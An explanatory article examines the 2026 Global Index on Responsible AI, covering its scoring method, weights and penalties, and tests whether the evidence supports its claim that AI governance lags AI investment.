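# The 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI and its finding that governance lags AI investment

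## What is the Global Index on Responsible AI?

The Global Index on Responsible AI compares countries by whether their national governments have rules for artificial intelligence (AI) that protect people's rights and safety, and whether they act on those rules. The Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank in South Africa, publishes the index and gives each country a score from 0 to 100. The second edition, released in July 2026, covers 135 countries and territories, whose average score is about 35. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* that AI is advancing faster than governments can govern it in the public interest. In its press release for the launch, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the Center singles out investment in AI as having outpaced government.

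Every country counts equally in the average, so Barbados has the same weight as India. The Center included countries where it could recruit a suitable researcher or already had a partner, so it did not choose the 135 to represent the world. Governments had no say in the selection.

Financial Nigeria, a business magazine, reports that the Index was released in Cape Town on 8 July. The location is less certain than the date, because the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), which predates the launch, describes a plan to present the Index that month on the sidelines of the UN Global Dialogue on AI. Cape Town may just be where the Center issued its announcement.

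### Who makes it and who pays

Rachel Adams founded the Center, runs it as chief executive and is the first author of the 2026 report. According to its 2025/2026 annual report, the Center was in its second year of operation and had a team of 13. The Index is one of its two flagship projects, alongside an observatory on responsible AI in Africa.

The main grant for the index came from Canada's International Development Research Centre, a public body that funds research in developing countries, and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, through their joint programme AI4Development (AI4D). The Canadian government and the Inter-American Development Bank also contributed money. AI4D's project page, *Global Index on Responsible AI*, lists aims that include tracking gaps in governance over time and giving civil society a way to influence AI policy.

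The Canadian and British governments help fund the Index, which also scores them. The report carries the usual disclaimer that its views are not those of its funders. The Center works with technology companies on other projects, and its annual report lists Google and Meta among its research partners. Adams and colleagues name neither company as a funder of the Index.

Seven partner organisations supported the collection of evidence:

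- the Balkan Investigative Reporting Regional Network
- the Caribbean Open Institute, in Jamaica
- the East-West Management Institute
- the Iniciativa Latinoamericana por los Datos Abiertos, an open-data group in Uruguay
- the Local Development Research Institute, in Kenya
- LIRNEasia, in Sri Lanka
- an observatory on responsible AI at the American University in Cairo

One researcher in each country searched for evidence. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) explain in *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* that these researchers filled in questionnaires in English but used sources in the national languages, and had to support each answer with a public document that others could check. A coordinator or regional supervisor then looked for omissions, a second reviewer checked the answers against the documents, and a central team compared results across countries.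 More than 160 people took part, including reviewers and coordinators.

The Index relies on many local researchers because most existing knowledge about AI governance concerns Europe and North America. Evidence from Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, Asia and the Middle East has been patchy or missing, and a researcher who reads only English would not find a ministerial order written in Kyrgyz.

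### The basis in human rights

Adeleke and colleagues define responsible AI as AI that people build, use and govern so that it respects human rights, harms nobody, leaves no group out and benefits the public. This definition distinguishes the Index from better-known ones. Stanford University's AI Index tracks research, investment and adoption, the Tortoise Global AI Index ranks countries by their AI capacity, and Oxford Insights rates how ready governments are to use AI. A country with excellent laboratories but few protections could score well on those measures and poorly on the Global Index on Responsible AI.

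The list of subjects comes largely from the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted in 2021. The Recommendation, which is not legally binding, sets out principles and policy areas. Adeleke and colleagues match ten principles and eleven policy areas to their indicators, the things they measure. For instance, the principle that humans should keep the final decision became an indicator called Human Oversight and Determination. Three indicators cover the principle of proportionality, under which a government should use AI only for legitimate aims and after weighing the risks. One of the three is a record of governments' own abuses.

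The index has no indicator for two of the UNESCO policy areas, health and international cooperation. Its one privacy indicator uses another organisation's data rather than the Center's own survey.

The index starts from human rights, rather than from one of the many lists of AI ethics, partly for practical reasons. Adeleke and colleagues cite the scholars Eileen Donahoe and Megan Metzger, who argue that human rights are already recognized worldwide, and often in national law, so nobody has to negotiate new values first. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 also covers many of the worries about AI: Article 2 deals with discrimination, Articles 8 to 11 with remedies and fair process, and Article 12 with privacy.

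The choice builds a political standard into the scores, so they are not neutral between political systems. One of the background measures is an index of egalitarian democracy, and activity by independent civic groups earns points. A government that suppresses such groups will score lower, however careful its technical rules are.

### Five dimensions and three pillars

The Index has 38 indicators. All but one of them sit in a grid whose rows are five subject groups, or "dimensions":

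- **Inclusion and Diversity** concerns the people whom AI is likeliest to harm or leave out, with indicators on gender equality, children's rights, and cultural and linguistic diversity.
- **Ethics and Sustainability** takes in fairness, transparency, human oversight and the environmental cost of AI.
- **Labour and Skills** puts training for an economy with AI next to protection for workers whom AI monitors, manages or displaces.
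- **Trust and Safety** runs from technical security to impact assessments, redress for people who suffer harm, and misinformation and violence that AI makes easier.
- **AI Use in Public Service** is about the state's own AI: how it buys systems, whether it discloses them, and what training its officials get.

The grid's columns are three kinds of evidence, called "pillars". *AI Policy* covers what national governments have written and done about AI, and counts most toward the score. *CSO Engagement* covers the work of civil society organisations (CSOs), such as advocacy groups, unions and community bodies, and, in the public-service row, whether governments involve them in making AI policy. *Enabling Conditions* covers broader conditions in the country, using other organisations' figures on things such as the rule of law, cybersecurity and whether poorer people can afford a phone.

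The remaining indicator, which is outside the grid, lowers a country's score if researchers found credible evidence that its government uses AI in ways that seriously threaten rights, such as mass surveillance with facial recognition.

### The terms behind the findings

Most of the report's findings are counts of frameworks. A *framework* is a national government's law, regulation, policy, strategy or guideline that deals with AI on the subject of a given indicator. For example, Nigeria's 2025 National Artificial Intelligence Strategy counts for the AI literacy indicator because it calls for teacher training and wider AI skills. The document need not be mainly about AI. Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law qualifies because it lets people contest fully automated decisions about them. A single document can count under many indicators, and a draft can count if work on it was visible during the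 study period, such as through a public consultation. European Union law counts for the member states because it binds them.

A framework is *binding* if it creates legal duties that someone can enforce. For example, in September 2025 Peru issued Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM, which forbids AI systems that manipulate or deceive people into making decisions and requires an assessment of the effects on human rights before high-risk systems are used. *Non-binding* frameworks, such as most strategies and guidelines, set aims or give advice.

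A *government-led initiative* is a programme, institution or activity led by a national government. For example, Nigeria's 3 Million Technical Talent programme carries out the country's strategy by training young people in AI and other technical skills. Initiatives also count where no framework exists, because some governments act before passing legislation.

The phrase *evidence of implementation*, which recurs throughout the report, links these two terms. A framework has such evidence when researchers found at least one government-led initiative that puts it into practice. This is a low threshold, met by a workshop for civil servants as well as by an independent regulator with staff and powers. Using these definitions, the researchers assessed 376 frameworks and 828 government-led initiatives, along with 615 initiatives by CSOs.

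The report uses *Global North* and *Global South* for developed and developing economies, as classified by the UN's statisticians. Canada, for example, is in the North and Peru is in the South. The South includes 98 of the 135 countries, and they vary so widely, from Singapore and Saudi Arabia to Chad, that an average for the group doesn't describe a typical country.

### The first edition

The Center published the first edition in 2024. It covered 138 countries, although AI4D says "over 140". Its main conclusion was similar to that of the 2026 edition. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (2024) found that progress toward responsible AI was "lagging far behind the development and adoption of AI". The first of its ten takeaways was that AI governance does not amount to responsible AI. Others were that few mechanisms protected human rights where AI was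 in use, and that gender equality remained a critical gap.

The claim that governance lags dates from 2024, two years before the second edition brought it into the news. The second edition has better data for testing one part of the claim, the gap between rules and action. In 2024, researchers noted whether a framework existed and whether it was enforceable, and recorded at most one government action per subject. For 2026, they also noted whether a framework names a body to carry it out and provides for monitoring. For policies and strategies, they noted whether there was a plan and a budget as well. They could record up to three initiatives per framework.

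Other changes also make the two editions harder to compare. The first had 19 subject areas in three dimensions, which the Center later regrouped into five. It also counted the work of universities and companies, which the second leaves out, partly to reduce the country researchers' workload. Adeleke and colleagues warn against comparing total scores across editions, because a country's score may have changed as a result of new policies or the new method. Narrower comparisons are possible, such as how many countries have a framework on a given subject and how many of those frameworks are binding. For these, the report uses the 130 countries that appear in both editions.

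### What the Index does not judge

The Index assesses governments, mostly on the policies they write and the initiatives they start. Researchers did not examine individual AI systems, for example to see whether a welfare algorithm treats applicants fairly, or assess the conduct or investments of AI companies. When Adams and colleagues write about the power of large technology firms, they draw on other people's research or give their own view.

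The Index's most important omission is effectiveness. Adeleke and colleagues state that it does not directly assess whether measures achieve their purpose or how AI systems affect people's rights in practice. A law that officials ignore can earn as many points as one they enforce, if the texts are alike and the researchers find as many initiatives for each. In a foreword to the report, Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, blurs this limitation by writing that the Index assesses whether promised protections reach the people most exposed to harm from AI. The methodology supports a more modest reading, that the scores show whether a government has made rules and visibly begun to act on them.

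The index counts only national or federal frameworks, so it excludes US state laws. It also requires a public source for every answer, so a government that publishes little may look less active than it is.

The survey evidence covers the period from 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025. Older rules still in force also count, such as Canada's 2019 directive on automated decisions, but later developments do not. The newest survey evidence was nine months old at the launch. The cut-off can matter a good deal to an individual country. Peru's decree appeared on 9 September 2025, three weeks before the period closed. If it had appeared a month later, Peru would have had to wait for the next edition to get full credit for it. The Gambia opened a national centre against misinformation in 2026, too late for this edition but within the period of the third, which is to cover October 2025 to September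 2027.

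## How is a country's score worked out?

For each country, one researcher fills in a questionnaire. It has up to 382 questions, Adams and colleagues report, though many appear only if an earlier answer makes them relevant. The answers for the 135 countries came to 68,138 data points, about 500 per country. The Center scored the answers with fixed formulas, added figures from other organisations, and took a weighted average. It has published the data, the formulas and its scoring script, so anyone can recalculate the scores.

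Under some of the formulas, a workshop earns a country as many points as a regulator, and a second policy document can lower its score.

### From documents to data

The Center recruited its researchers partly through calls such as *Invitation to Collaborate*, which went to members of a network of research centres and sought independent organisations as partners. Researchers received a two-page guide to each indicator, with definitions and references to international agreements.

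Researchers archived the web pages they relied on, and the Center kept copies of documents, so reviewers can still check a source that has gone offline. Researchers and reviewers could ask about unclear instructions in a shared forum, where the Center gave rulings for everyone to follow. Reviewers could send a questionnaire back several times before approving it, and the survey system logged each comment and correction.

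These records make it possible to trace a score back to its sources, but they are less help with documents the researcher never found. In the process Adeleke and colleagues describe, coordinators look for omissions, but nobody repeats the search independently. If a researcher overlooked a ministry's guideline and the coordinator did not know of it either, the country would lose the points.

The European Union needed a separate procedure because its laws apply in many of the countries in the index. One researcher with long experience of the debates in Brussels led an assessment of EU law, which the researchers for the other member states then discussed. They accepted three EU laws as binding frameworks: the AI Act, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and the General Data Protection Regulation. These laws count toward 10 of the 17 policy indicators. Member states therefore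 receive many points before their national rules are counted, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for much of the member states' strong performance.

The survey also limits how much a researcher can record. Each indicator has room for two frameworks, with up to three initiatives for each. A government with 20 programmes on AI skills can earn no more for them than a government with three.

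### Points for frameworks

The AI Policy pillar has 17 indicators. On each one, a country can earn up to 16 points for its frameworks and up to 6 for its initiatives. The Center then rescales the total so that 22 points become 100:

AI Policy indicator = (framework points + initiative points) ÷ 22 × 100

Most of the framework points depend on the type of document. A binding law earns 12 points, and policies, strategies and white papers appear to earn one point less than laws do:

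| Type of document | Binding | Non-binding |
|---|---|---|
| Law or regulation, national or international | 12 | 11 |
| Policy, strategy or white paper | 11 | 10 |
| Guideline | 7 | 7 |
| Draft | 1 | 1 |

A framework can earn up to 4 more points for its features:

- **Scope:** 1 point if it applies across sectors, and none if it covers only one, such as banking.
- **Consultation:** 1 point if the government consulted stakeholders about it.
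- **Operationalisation:** up to 1 point for provisions that help to put it into practice. For policies, strategies and white papers, a responsible body, a plan, a budget and monitoring are worth a quarter of a point each. For laws, only the body and the monitoring count, at half a point each.
- **Coverage:** up to 1 point, depending on how many of the indicator's three or four elements it deals with. Partial treatment of an element earns half credit.

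The Center does not collect information on consultation or operationalisation for guidelines and drafts, so a guideline can score at most 9 points and a draft at most 3.

Suppose a government publishes a non-binding strategy that covers all sectors. The government consulted outside groups, and the strategy names a responsible ministry and includes a plan, but no budget or monitoring. It deals fully with two of the four elements on a given subject. The strategy earns 10 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 13 points.

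The Center can then make two deductions. It multiplies a framework's points by 0.9 if the framework exempts defence and security, and halves them if the framework is the country's only one on the subject and has partial reach. Partial reach usually means that the framework applies only to the state or only to private actors. An AI literacy framework has partial reach if it leaves out some levels of education, and a public-sector skills framework does if it covers only the civil service or only the judiciary. The deduction for reach doesn't apply to procurement or to disclosure of the government's own algorithms, since those subjects concern only the state.

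The points still depend mostly on whether frameworks exist, although Adeleke and colleagues present this scoring as a move away from checking only that. A non-binding strategy gets 10 points whatever it contains, and its features can add only 4. Including a budget adds a quarter of a point. The questions the Center added for this edition therefore have little effect on the scores.

Legal force also counts for little. A binding law scores only 2 points more than a non-binding strategy with the same features. An otherwise perfect law would lose 1.6 points for exempting defence and security, but only 1 point for not being binding. The small gap fits poorly with the report's strong emphasis on enforceable protection, though it has some justification, since a binding law may mention AI only in passing while a strategy directs real spending.

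### Points for initiatives

Each initiative is worth 2 points. If a country has two frameworks on a subject, the Center counts the initiatives under each and uses the larger number:

Initiative points = 2 × the larger count (maximum 3)

A government with three initiatives under one framework therefore gets the full 6 points, while a government with four initiatives split evenly between two frameworks gets only 4.

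An initiative's type, cost and reach do not affect the score. Adams and colleagues state that the Center codes initiatives by number. A training course therefore earns 2 points, the same as a regulator with the power to investigate. Those 2 points also equal the difference in score between a non-binding strategy and a binding law.

The invented cases below show how the formula works for a single indicator. In each case, the frameworks apply to both the state and private actors and don't exempt defence.

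| Invented case | Framework points | Initiative points | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect binding law, no initiatives | 16 | 0 | 72.7 |
| Perfect binding law, one regulator | 16 | 2 | 81.8 |
| Perfect binding law, three workshops | 16 | 6 | 100 |
| Non-binding strategy for all sectors with half coverage and no other features, three workshops | 11.5 | 6 | 79.5 |
| Perfect binding law and a guideline with the maximum 9 points, no initiatives | 12.5 | 0 | 56.8 |
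| Perfect binding law and a draft with the maximum 3 points, no initiatives | 9.5 | 0 | 43.2 |
| No framework, three workshops | 0 | 6 | 27.3 |

A non-binding strategy with three workshops scores higher than a perfect law with no initiatives, even if the strategy leaves out half the subject. Rewarding action is reasonable, because a law that no one has begun to apply may not yet protect anybody, but it is less reasonable to give more points for three workshops than for a regulator.

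The fall in score from adding a second framework is harder to defend. It happens because the Center averages the two, assuming that they complement each other, but if they do, adding one should not lower the score. In the table, adding a guideline lowers the score of the country with the perfect law by 16 points, and adding a draft lowers it by almost 30. The Center could have avoided this by using the better of the two frameworks, as it already does with initiatives. Researchers could also avoid it by leaving out the weaker document, but the score would then depend on a choice unrelated to the country's policies.

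A weak second framework can also raise the score. The Center halves the points of a single framework with partial reach, so a perfect law that covers only the state earns 8 points instead of 16. If the government adds a guideline worth 9 points, the deduction no longer applies, and the average of the two is 12.5. This is true even if the guideline also covers only the state.

Each indicator makes up only 3 or 4% of the overall score, so a single anomaly of this kind changes the score little. But the effects can add up, because one document often counts under many indicators. A country with perfect laws on ten subjects could lose about 10 points overall if researchers also recorded a draft on each subject.

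### Points for civil society

In four of the five dimensions, the CSO Engagement score depends on what civil society groups have done. Researchers could record up to six initiatives per dimension, each of a different type, such as litigation, research or public awareness. The Center first works out the breadth of each initiative, by dividing the number of subjects that it contributes to by the number in the dimension. It then averages these figures and adjusts for the number of initiatives:

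CSO score = average breadth × adjustment

The adjustment is 0.25 for one initiative, 0.5 for two, 0.75 for three and 1 for four or more.

This measure rewards broad work over specialised work. The Center counts seven subjects under Trust and Safety, including consumer protection and data sharing. A lawsuit that stops one harmful system might contribute to only one of them, giving it a breadth of 0.14, while a general report on AI ethics could contribute to all seven. An extra initiative can also lower the score. Four initiatives that each contribute to three of four subjects average 0.75, but adding a fifth that contributes to only one lowers the average to 0.65.

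The Center converts these scores to a scale of 0 to 100 by dividing them by 0.8125, the highest figure any country reached in any of the four dimensions. One of the printed equations multiplies them by 81 instead, but the published results fit the division. For example, Saudi Arabia's score for the pillar is 1.54. This matches the result for a single initiative on one of four subjects, where 0.25 × 0.25 ÷ 0.8125 gives 7.69%, which is then divided by five.

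For the fifth dimension, AI Use in Public Service, the Center instead scores the government on whether it consulted CSOs when drafting its national AI policy, whether the policy gives them a continuing role, and whether any arrangements for that role are already operating. If the policy is still a draft, its provisions count for half.

### Points for general conditions

The Center takes the 15 measures of Enabling Conditions from bodies such as the World Bank and the International Telecommunication Union. It rescales each measure so that the worst-placed country gets 0 and the best-placed gets 100.

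Scores for Enabling Conditions are therefore relative to other countries, whereas a score of 100 for AI Policy means that a country has earned every available point. It is much easier to get close to 100 in Enabling Conditions, where Norway scores 94, than in AI Policy, where the highest score is the Netherlands' 76.5. A country's Enabling Conditions score can also change when nothing in that country has changed, because the best or worst performer's results have.

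The outside sources cover 96% of the countries on average. Where a figure is missing, the Center first looks for an older one from the same source. If there is none, it normally uses the average for countries in the same region and income group. Most countries need few or no such estimates, but Palestine lacked figures for eight of the 15 measures and Kosovo for seven.

### The weights

The Center averages the indicators in each cell of its grid, so that every dimension has one figure for each pillar. It then combines the three:

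Dimension score = 0.6 × AI Policy + 0.1 × CSO Engagement + 0.3 × Enabling Conditions

The average of the five dimension scores is the country's score before any penalty. All five count equally.

Saint Lucia's AI Policy score of 0.61 is exactly what one initiative yields in a dimension with three policy indicators. The initiative earns 2 of 22 points, or 9.09%. Averaging over the three indicators reduces this to 3.03, and averaging over the five dimensions reduces it to 0.61. After the 60% weight, the initiative adds 0.36 to the country's overall score of 16.46, and the rest comes from Enabling Conditions.

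The weights are a matter of judgement. For the first edition, the Center's core team divided 100 points among the pillars, considering how relevant each was to responsible AI and to policy, and how reliable the data were. The team gave 80 points to government frameworks and actions and 20 to non-state actors. Adeleke and colleagues write that the new weights keep the core assumption that government policy is the main driver of responsible AI. They give civil society only 10% because its influence on policy is indirect and the data vary more between countries, but they hope to raise its weight as the data improve. Enabling Conditions receive 30% because they affect whether good AI governance is feasible and effective.

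The assumption about government policy is plausible, but the Index does not measure outcomes and so cannot test it. The claim of continuity is only partly right. In the first edition, non-state actors had a quarter of the weight of government frameworks and actions. Civil society now has a sixth of the weight of AI Policy, partly because its pillar no longer includes universities and companies.

Giving every dimension equal weight also makes some indicators count more than others, because the dimensions contain different numbers of them. Ethics and Sustainability has only two measures of general conditions, the rule of law and the share of electricity from low-carbon sources, and each makes up 3% of the overall score. A country with plenty of hydroelectric dams therefore gains points for responsible AI even if it uses no AI. Trust and Safety has five measures of general conditions, including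 data protection and privacy, and each makes up 1.2%. Low-carbon electricity counts two and a half times as much as privacy, and as much as having rules and initiatives on the transparency of AI.

Adeleke and colleagues kept equal weights within each cell so that the Index would be simple and easy to explain, although a statistical audit found the fairness indicator somewhat redundant.

Averaging also lets strengths make up for gaps. A country with full marks for reskilling and AI literacy, but no rules or initiatives to protect workers, would still score 67 for AI Policy in the Labour and Skills dimension.

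### How much of the score is about AI

Before penalties, the average country scores about 36 points. AI Policy and Enabling Conditions each contribute roughly 17 of those, and CSO Engagement contributes just under 2. Enabling Conditions have half the weight of AI Policy but contribute as much because countries score about twice as high on them, with an average of about 57 compared with 28 for AI Policy.

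Nearly half of the average score of 35 therefore comes from measures that are mostly not about AI. This makes governments' work on AI look somewhat better than the Center's evidence suggests.

The effect is strongest at the lower end. Researchers found nothing in Kosovo that earned points for AI Policy, yet its overall score is 18.59. All but 0.3 points of that come from Enabling Conditions, for which the Center had to estimate almost half the figures. Somalia scores 9.6 for AI Policy but only 12.05 overall, because its score for Enabling Conditions is 21, compared with Kosovo's 61.

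Whether this is a flaw depends on what the score is for. Courts and press freedom matter when judging how well people are likely to fare when a government adopts AI, since a right of appeal does little good without judges who will hear the case. The AI Policy score is a better guide than the total to what a government has done about AI.

### Nigeria's score, two ways

Nigeria's published score is 45.93. Its pillar scores are 51.18 for AI Policy, 26.94 for CSO Engagement and 41.76 for Enabling Conditions, so the calculation by pillar is:

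0.6 × 51.18 + 0.1 × 26.94 + 0.3 × 41.76 = 30.71 + 2.69 + 12.53 = 45.93

The calculation by dimension starts from Nigeria's five dimension scores, which are 23.65 for AI Use in Public Service, 40.85 for Labour and Skills, 49.63 for Ethics and Sustainability, 52.06 for Inclusion and Diversity, and 63.45 for Trust and Safety:

(23.65 + 40.85 + 49.63 + 52.06 + 63.45) ÷ 5 = 45.93

The two calculations must give the same result because the Center uses the same pillar weights in every dimension. The calculation by pillar shows that two thirds of Nigeria's points come from AI Policy, a much larger share than in the average country. Nigeria's weakest area in the calculation by dimension is clearly the government's own use of AI. Researchers documented no unacceptable uses of AI by the Nigerian government, so the Center subtracts no penalty.

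### The penalty

For countries with such cases, the penalty is the last step. Researchers could record one case in each of seven categories, such as social scoring or the use of AI in armed conflict. The Center multiplies the country's score by a figure that depends on the number of cases:

| Documented cases | Multiplier | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | None |
| 1 | 0.96 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.93 | 7% |
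| 3 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 4 or more | 0.90 | 10% |

The Netherlands lost the most points. Its five dimensions average 77.23, which would have put it ahead of Norway, at 75.26, but the maximum penalty reduced its final score to 77.23 × 0.90 = 69.51. Norway had no documented cases, so it lost no points.

Adeleke and colleagues apply the penalty at the end so that it doesn't alter the dimension and pillar scores, and so that good performance elsewhere cannot fully make up for abuse. But the penalty is a percentage, so a country with a high score loses more points than a country with a low one. One documented case lowered Canada's score by 2.3 points and Myanmar's by 0.5.

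The penalty depends only on how many of the seven categories have a documented case, so a local trial of facial recognition could count as much as surveillance of a whole population. The first category lowers the score the most, and each additional one lowers it less. A fifth would not lower it at all, though no country had more than four. Even a government with documented cases in all seven would keep 90% of its score. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may not reflect the scale or severity of abuses, and that a country engaged in serious violations may still score relatively well.

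## Does the evidence show that governance lags AI investment?

Adams and colleagues mainly infer that public capacity to govern AI "is not keeping pace" with investment, development and adoption. Global corporate investment in AI rose from about $200 billion in 2023 to $581.7 billion in 2025, and they report that 53% of people have used generative AI. Yet the average country scores about 35 out of 100 on the index. Of the 135 governments, 128 have made some commitment to responsible AI, but researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a framework covers a subject.

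These numbers show that AI is growing quickly and that many governments have done little to govern it. But a single score can't measure how fast governance is growing, so the numbers don't show that it is growing more slowly than investment. The 53% figure also covers only the United States.

### What the $581.7 billion includes

The figures for investment and use come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The investment total covers four kinds of deal that the data company Quid tracks: private investment (such as venture capital), mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes, and public offerings. Private investment made up $344.7 billion of the 2025 total, and mergers and acquisitions $214.4 billion.

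The total is only a rough guide to how fast AI is spreading. An acquisition changes who owns a company but may not add any AI. But the four categories leave out what companies spend from their own funds on data centres and chips, and Google alone reported more than $150 billion of capital spending in 2025. They also leave out most state money. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

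How fast investment has grown depends heavily on the starting year:

| Year | Global corporate investment in AI ($ billion) | Growth from that year to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 221.9 | 162% |
| 2021 | 360.7 | 61% |
| 2022 | 253.3 | 130% |
| 2023 | 201.0 | 189% |
| 2024 | 253.0 | 130% |
| 2025 | 581.7 | |

Adams and colleagues say that investment "nearly tripled", but they measure from a low point, after investment had fallen by 44% between 2021 and 2023. They had a reason to start there, since their study period began in November 2023. Measured from the previous peak, investment rose by 61%.

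About 86% of the increase in AI investment since 2023 came in 2025, and the survey closed at the end of September that year. Governments had only months to respond to most of the new money, and few legislatures act that quickly.

Private AI investment is also very concentrated. The United States received $285.9 billion in 2025, or 83% of the total, while China received $12.4 billion and the United Kingdom $5.9 billion. But the United States is only one of the 135 countries in the Index average. The Global Center on AI Governance puts the US score at about 53. An average weighted by private AI investment would also be roughly 53, because the United States would dominate it.

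The average of 35 therefore mostly reflects countries that receive little of the investment, although 53 is still not a good score. People in those countries may use AI products from abroad, so for most of the 135 countries it is more relevant to compare AI rules with AI use than with investment.

### Where the 53% comes from

The executive summary of the 2026 report says that 53% of "the global population" has used generative AI, and the Center's press release repeats the claim. But Stanford HAI took the figure from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey that covers only adults aged 18 to 64 in the United States (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*).

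The mistake is easy to make because Stanford HAI calls the figure "population-level adoption" in its list of main findings without naming a country, then immediately compares countries using different data. A note under a chart gives the age range and the survey's name, but not the country.

Those other data come from Microsoft, which estimates use in each country from its own records of activity. It ranks the United States 24th, at 28.3%. Only the United Arab Emirates, at 64%, and Singapore, at 61%, exceed 53%, and Norway is third at 46%, so the world average on this measure cannot be 53%. Adams and colleagues also report that ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users in early 2026, roughly an eighth of humanity. Some people use only other services, so the true share is higher, but probably well short of half.

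Even after the correction, the evidence supports the claim that use is spreading fast, at least in the United States. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick et al., 2025) found that adoption there had risen by 10 percentage points in a year, to 54.6%, and Stanford HAI gives 56% for early 2026. But use is not high everywhere. Microsoft's figures are lower in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and Africa also has the lowest average score on the Index, 22. Many of the countries with the fewest rules probably have relatively few users as well.

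### Why a score of 35 cannot show a lag

None of the Index's 38 indicators measures investment, so the average score would still be 35 if investors had put half as much money into AI in 2025.

The score also covers only one period, and it takes at least two to show that governance lags in the sense of growing more slowly than investment. The Center has an earlier edition, but Adeleke and colleagues rule out comparing overall scores because the method has changed. Yet IDRC, the Canadian funder of the Index, says on its web page *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections* that the first edition "confirmed" that AI development was far outpacing efforts to protect human rights, although the Center had measured governance only once by then.

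A more defensible reading is that governance falls short of what people need, however fast it is developing. A low score is relevant to that reading, but 35 is low only relative to a maximum that the Center chose, and no one has shown that people are safe at 60 or 100 and unsafe at 35. The individual findings support this reading better than the average does, because it is easier to judge whether people need protection from a government's secret use of algorithms than whether a country needs another 20 points.

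### What grew between the editions

The two editions do allow a comparison of coverage, meaning the number of subjects on which a country has at least one framework. Across the 130 countries in both editions, coverage rose in both of the report's groups:

| Group | Average subjects covered, first edition | Average subjects covered, second edition | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global South | 2.5 | 4.7 | 83% |
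| Global North | 8.2 | 11.1 | 35% |

The press release gives 88% for the Global South, a figure calculated from rounded averages. The correct figure is 83%, which Adams and colleagues calculated from the unrounded averages, 2.547 and 4.653.

The North gained more subjects per country on average, 2.9 compared with 2.1 in the South, and the gap widened from about 5.7 subjects to 6.4. The South appears to be catching up in percentage terms because it started from so little. It still accounts for 203 of the 306 new cases because it has more countries. A case is one country covering one subject, so a single broad strategy can produce several.

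Some of the growth may come from changes in classification. The first edition treated drafts as government actions, while the second can count an active draft as a framework. The second edition also splits what was a single subject, labour protection and the right to work, into separate indicators for worker protections and retraining. Adeleke and colleagues reviewed the older evidence on this subject and assigned it to one or both of the new indicators, which should limit the distortion.

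Comparing these growth rates with the 189% for investment can't establish a lag, because governance would have grown more slowly on these measures whatever governments did. Coverage, unlike investment, has an upper limit. The Index has 17 policy subjects, so the North's average could have grown to little more than double its starting level of 8.2, even if every government had covered all of them. The overall score has the same problem, since tripling 35 would take it past the maximum of 100.

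There is also no way to convert subjects into dollars. The first framework on children's rights may change a great deal, while another billion dollars for a company that already has $40 billion may change very little, or the reverse. If a country's existing law already applies to every system that the money pays for, the country could need no new law when investment doubles.

### What a proper test would need

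Suppose a country has 100 AI systems that make decisions about people, and enforceable rules cover 30 of them. Two years later it has 300 systems, and the rules cover 120. Governance has grown faster than AI, raising the share of systems covered from 30% to 40%, but the number not covered has risen from 70 to 180. Whether governance is catching up or falling behind therefore depends on whether we compare growth rates or count the systems without enforceable rules.

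To test this, researchers would therefore have to choose a definition and then find a quantity that connects AI with governance, such as the share of automated welfare decisions that a person can appeal to a regulator with the power to reverse them. They would have to measure it the same way at least twice, and preferably more often, because two measurements are not enough to distinguish a trend from a single burst of lawmaking. This would take far more work than counting documents, because few governments publish lists of the AI systems they use, let alone those that companies use.

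Researchers could also measure lag as the time between a technology coming into wide use and rules for it taking effect. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began to apply in August 2025, nearly three years after the release of ChatGPT. Over about the same period, more than half of working-age Americans took up generative AI. Other responses have come faster, such as California's law on companion chatbots, which passed in October 2025, about seven weeks after lawsuits brought such products under closer scrutiny in the United States. The measured delay depends on the starting point, which in California's case could reasonably be years earlier, when people first began to use the chatbots.

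Someone could use existing data to check whether coverage grew less in the countries where investment grew more. Stanford HAI publishes private investment for the largest recipients, and the Center publishes coverage for both editions. The test would be weak, because the United States would be an extreme outlier and most of the 130 countries receive almost none of the money. It would still test the claim more directly than comparing the world total for investment with an average score.

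### Evidence from outside the Index

Counts of laws seem to contradict the Center's conclusion. Stanford HAI found no AI-related laws in the G20 group of large economies in 2016, and 11 that passed in 2025 alone. US states passed fewer than 10 in 2020 and 150 in 2025, more than a fifteenfold increase, while global corporate investment in AI grew 2.6 times over the same five years. The Index does not count any of these state laws.

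The comparison is no better than the Center's, though its result is the opposite. Stanford HAI itself warns that the number of laws doesn't measure their significance. Some of the laws don't restrict AI. Japan's 2025 law promotes AI research and use, and Montana's Right to Compute Act protects people's use of computing from government restrictions.

Counts of harm fit the Center's conclusion better. Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. That is a 55% rise, though Adams and colleagues give 46%, perhaps because editors added cases between the two counts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which gathers cases automatically from news in many languages, counted a record 435 in January 2026.

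Incident counts can rise without governance getting weaker, because they also rise when more people use AI and when journalists pay more attention to it. If use had doubled while incidents rose by 55%, the average use would have become safer. Human editors select the cases for the AI Incident Database and draw mostly on English-language media, so it also poorly represents many of the countries that score lowest on the Index.

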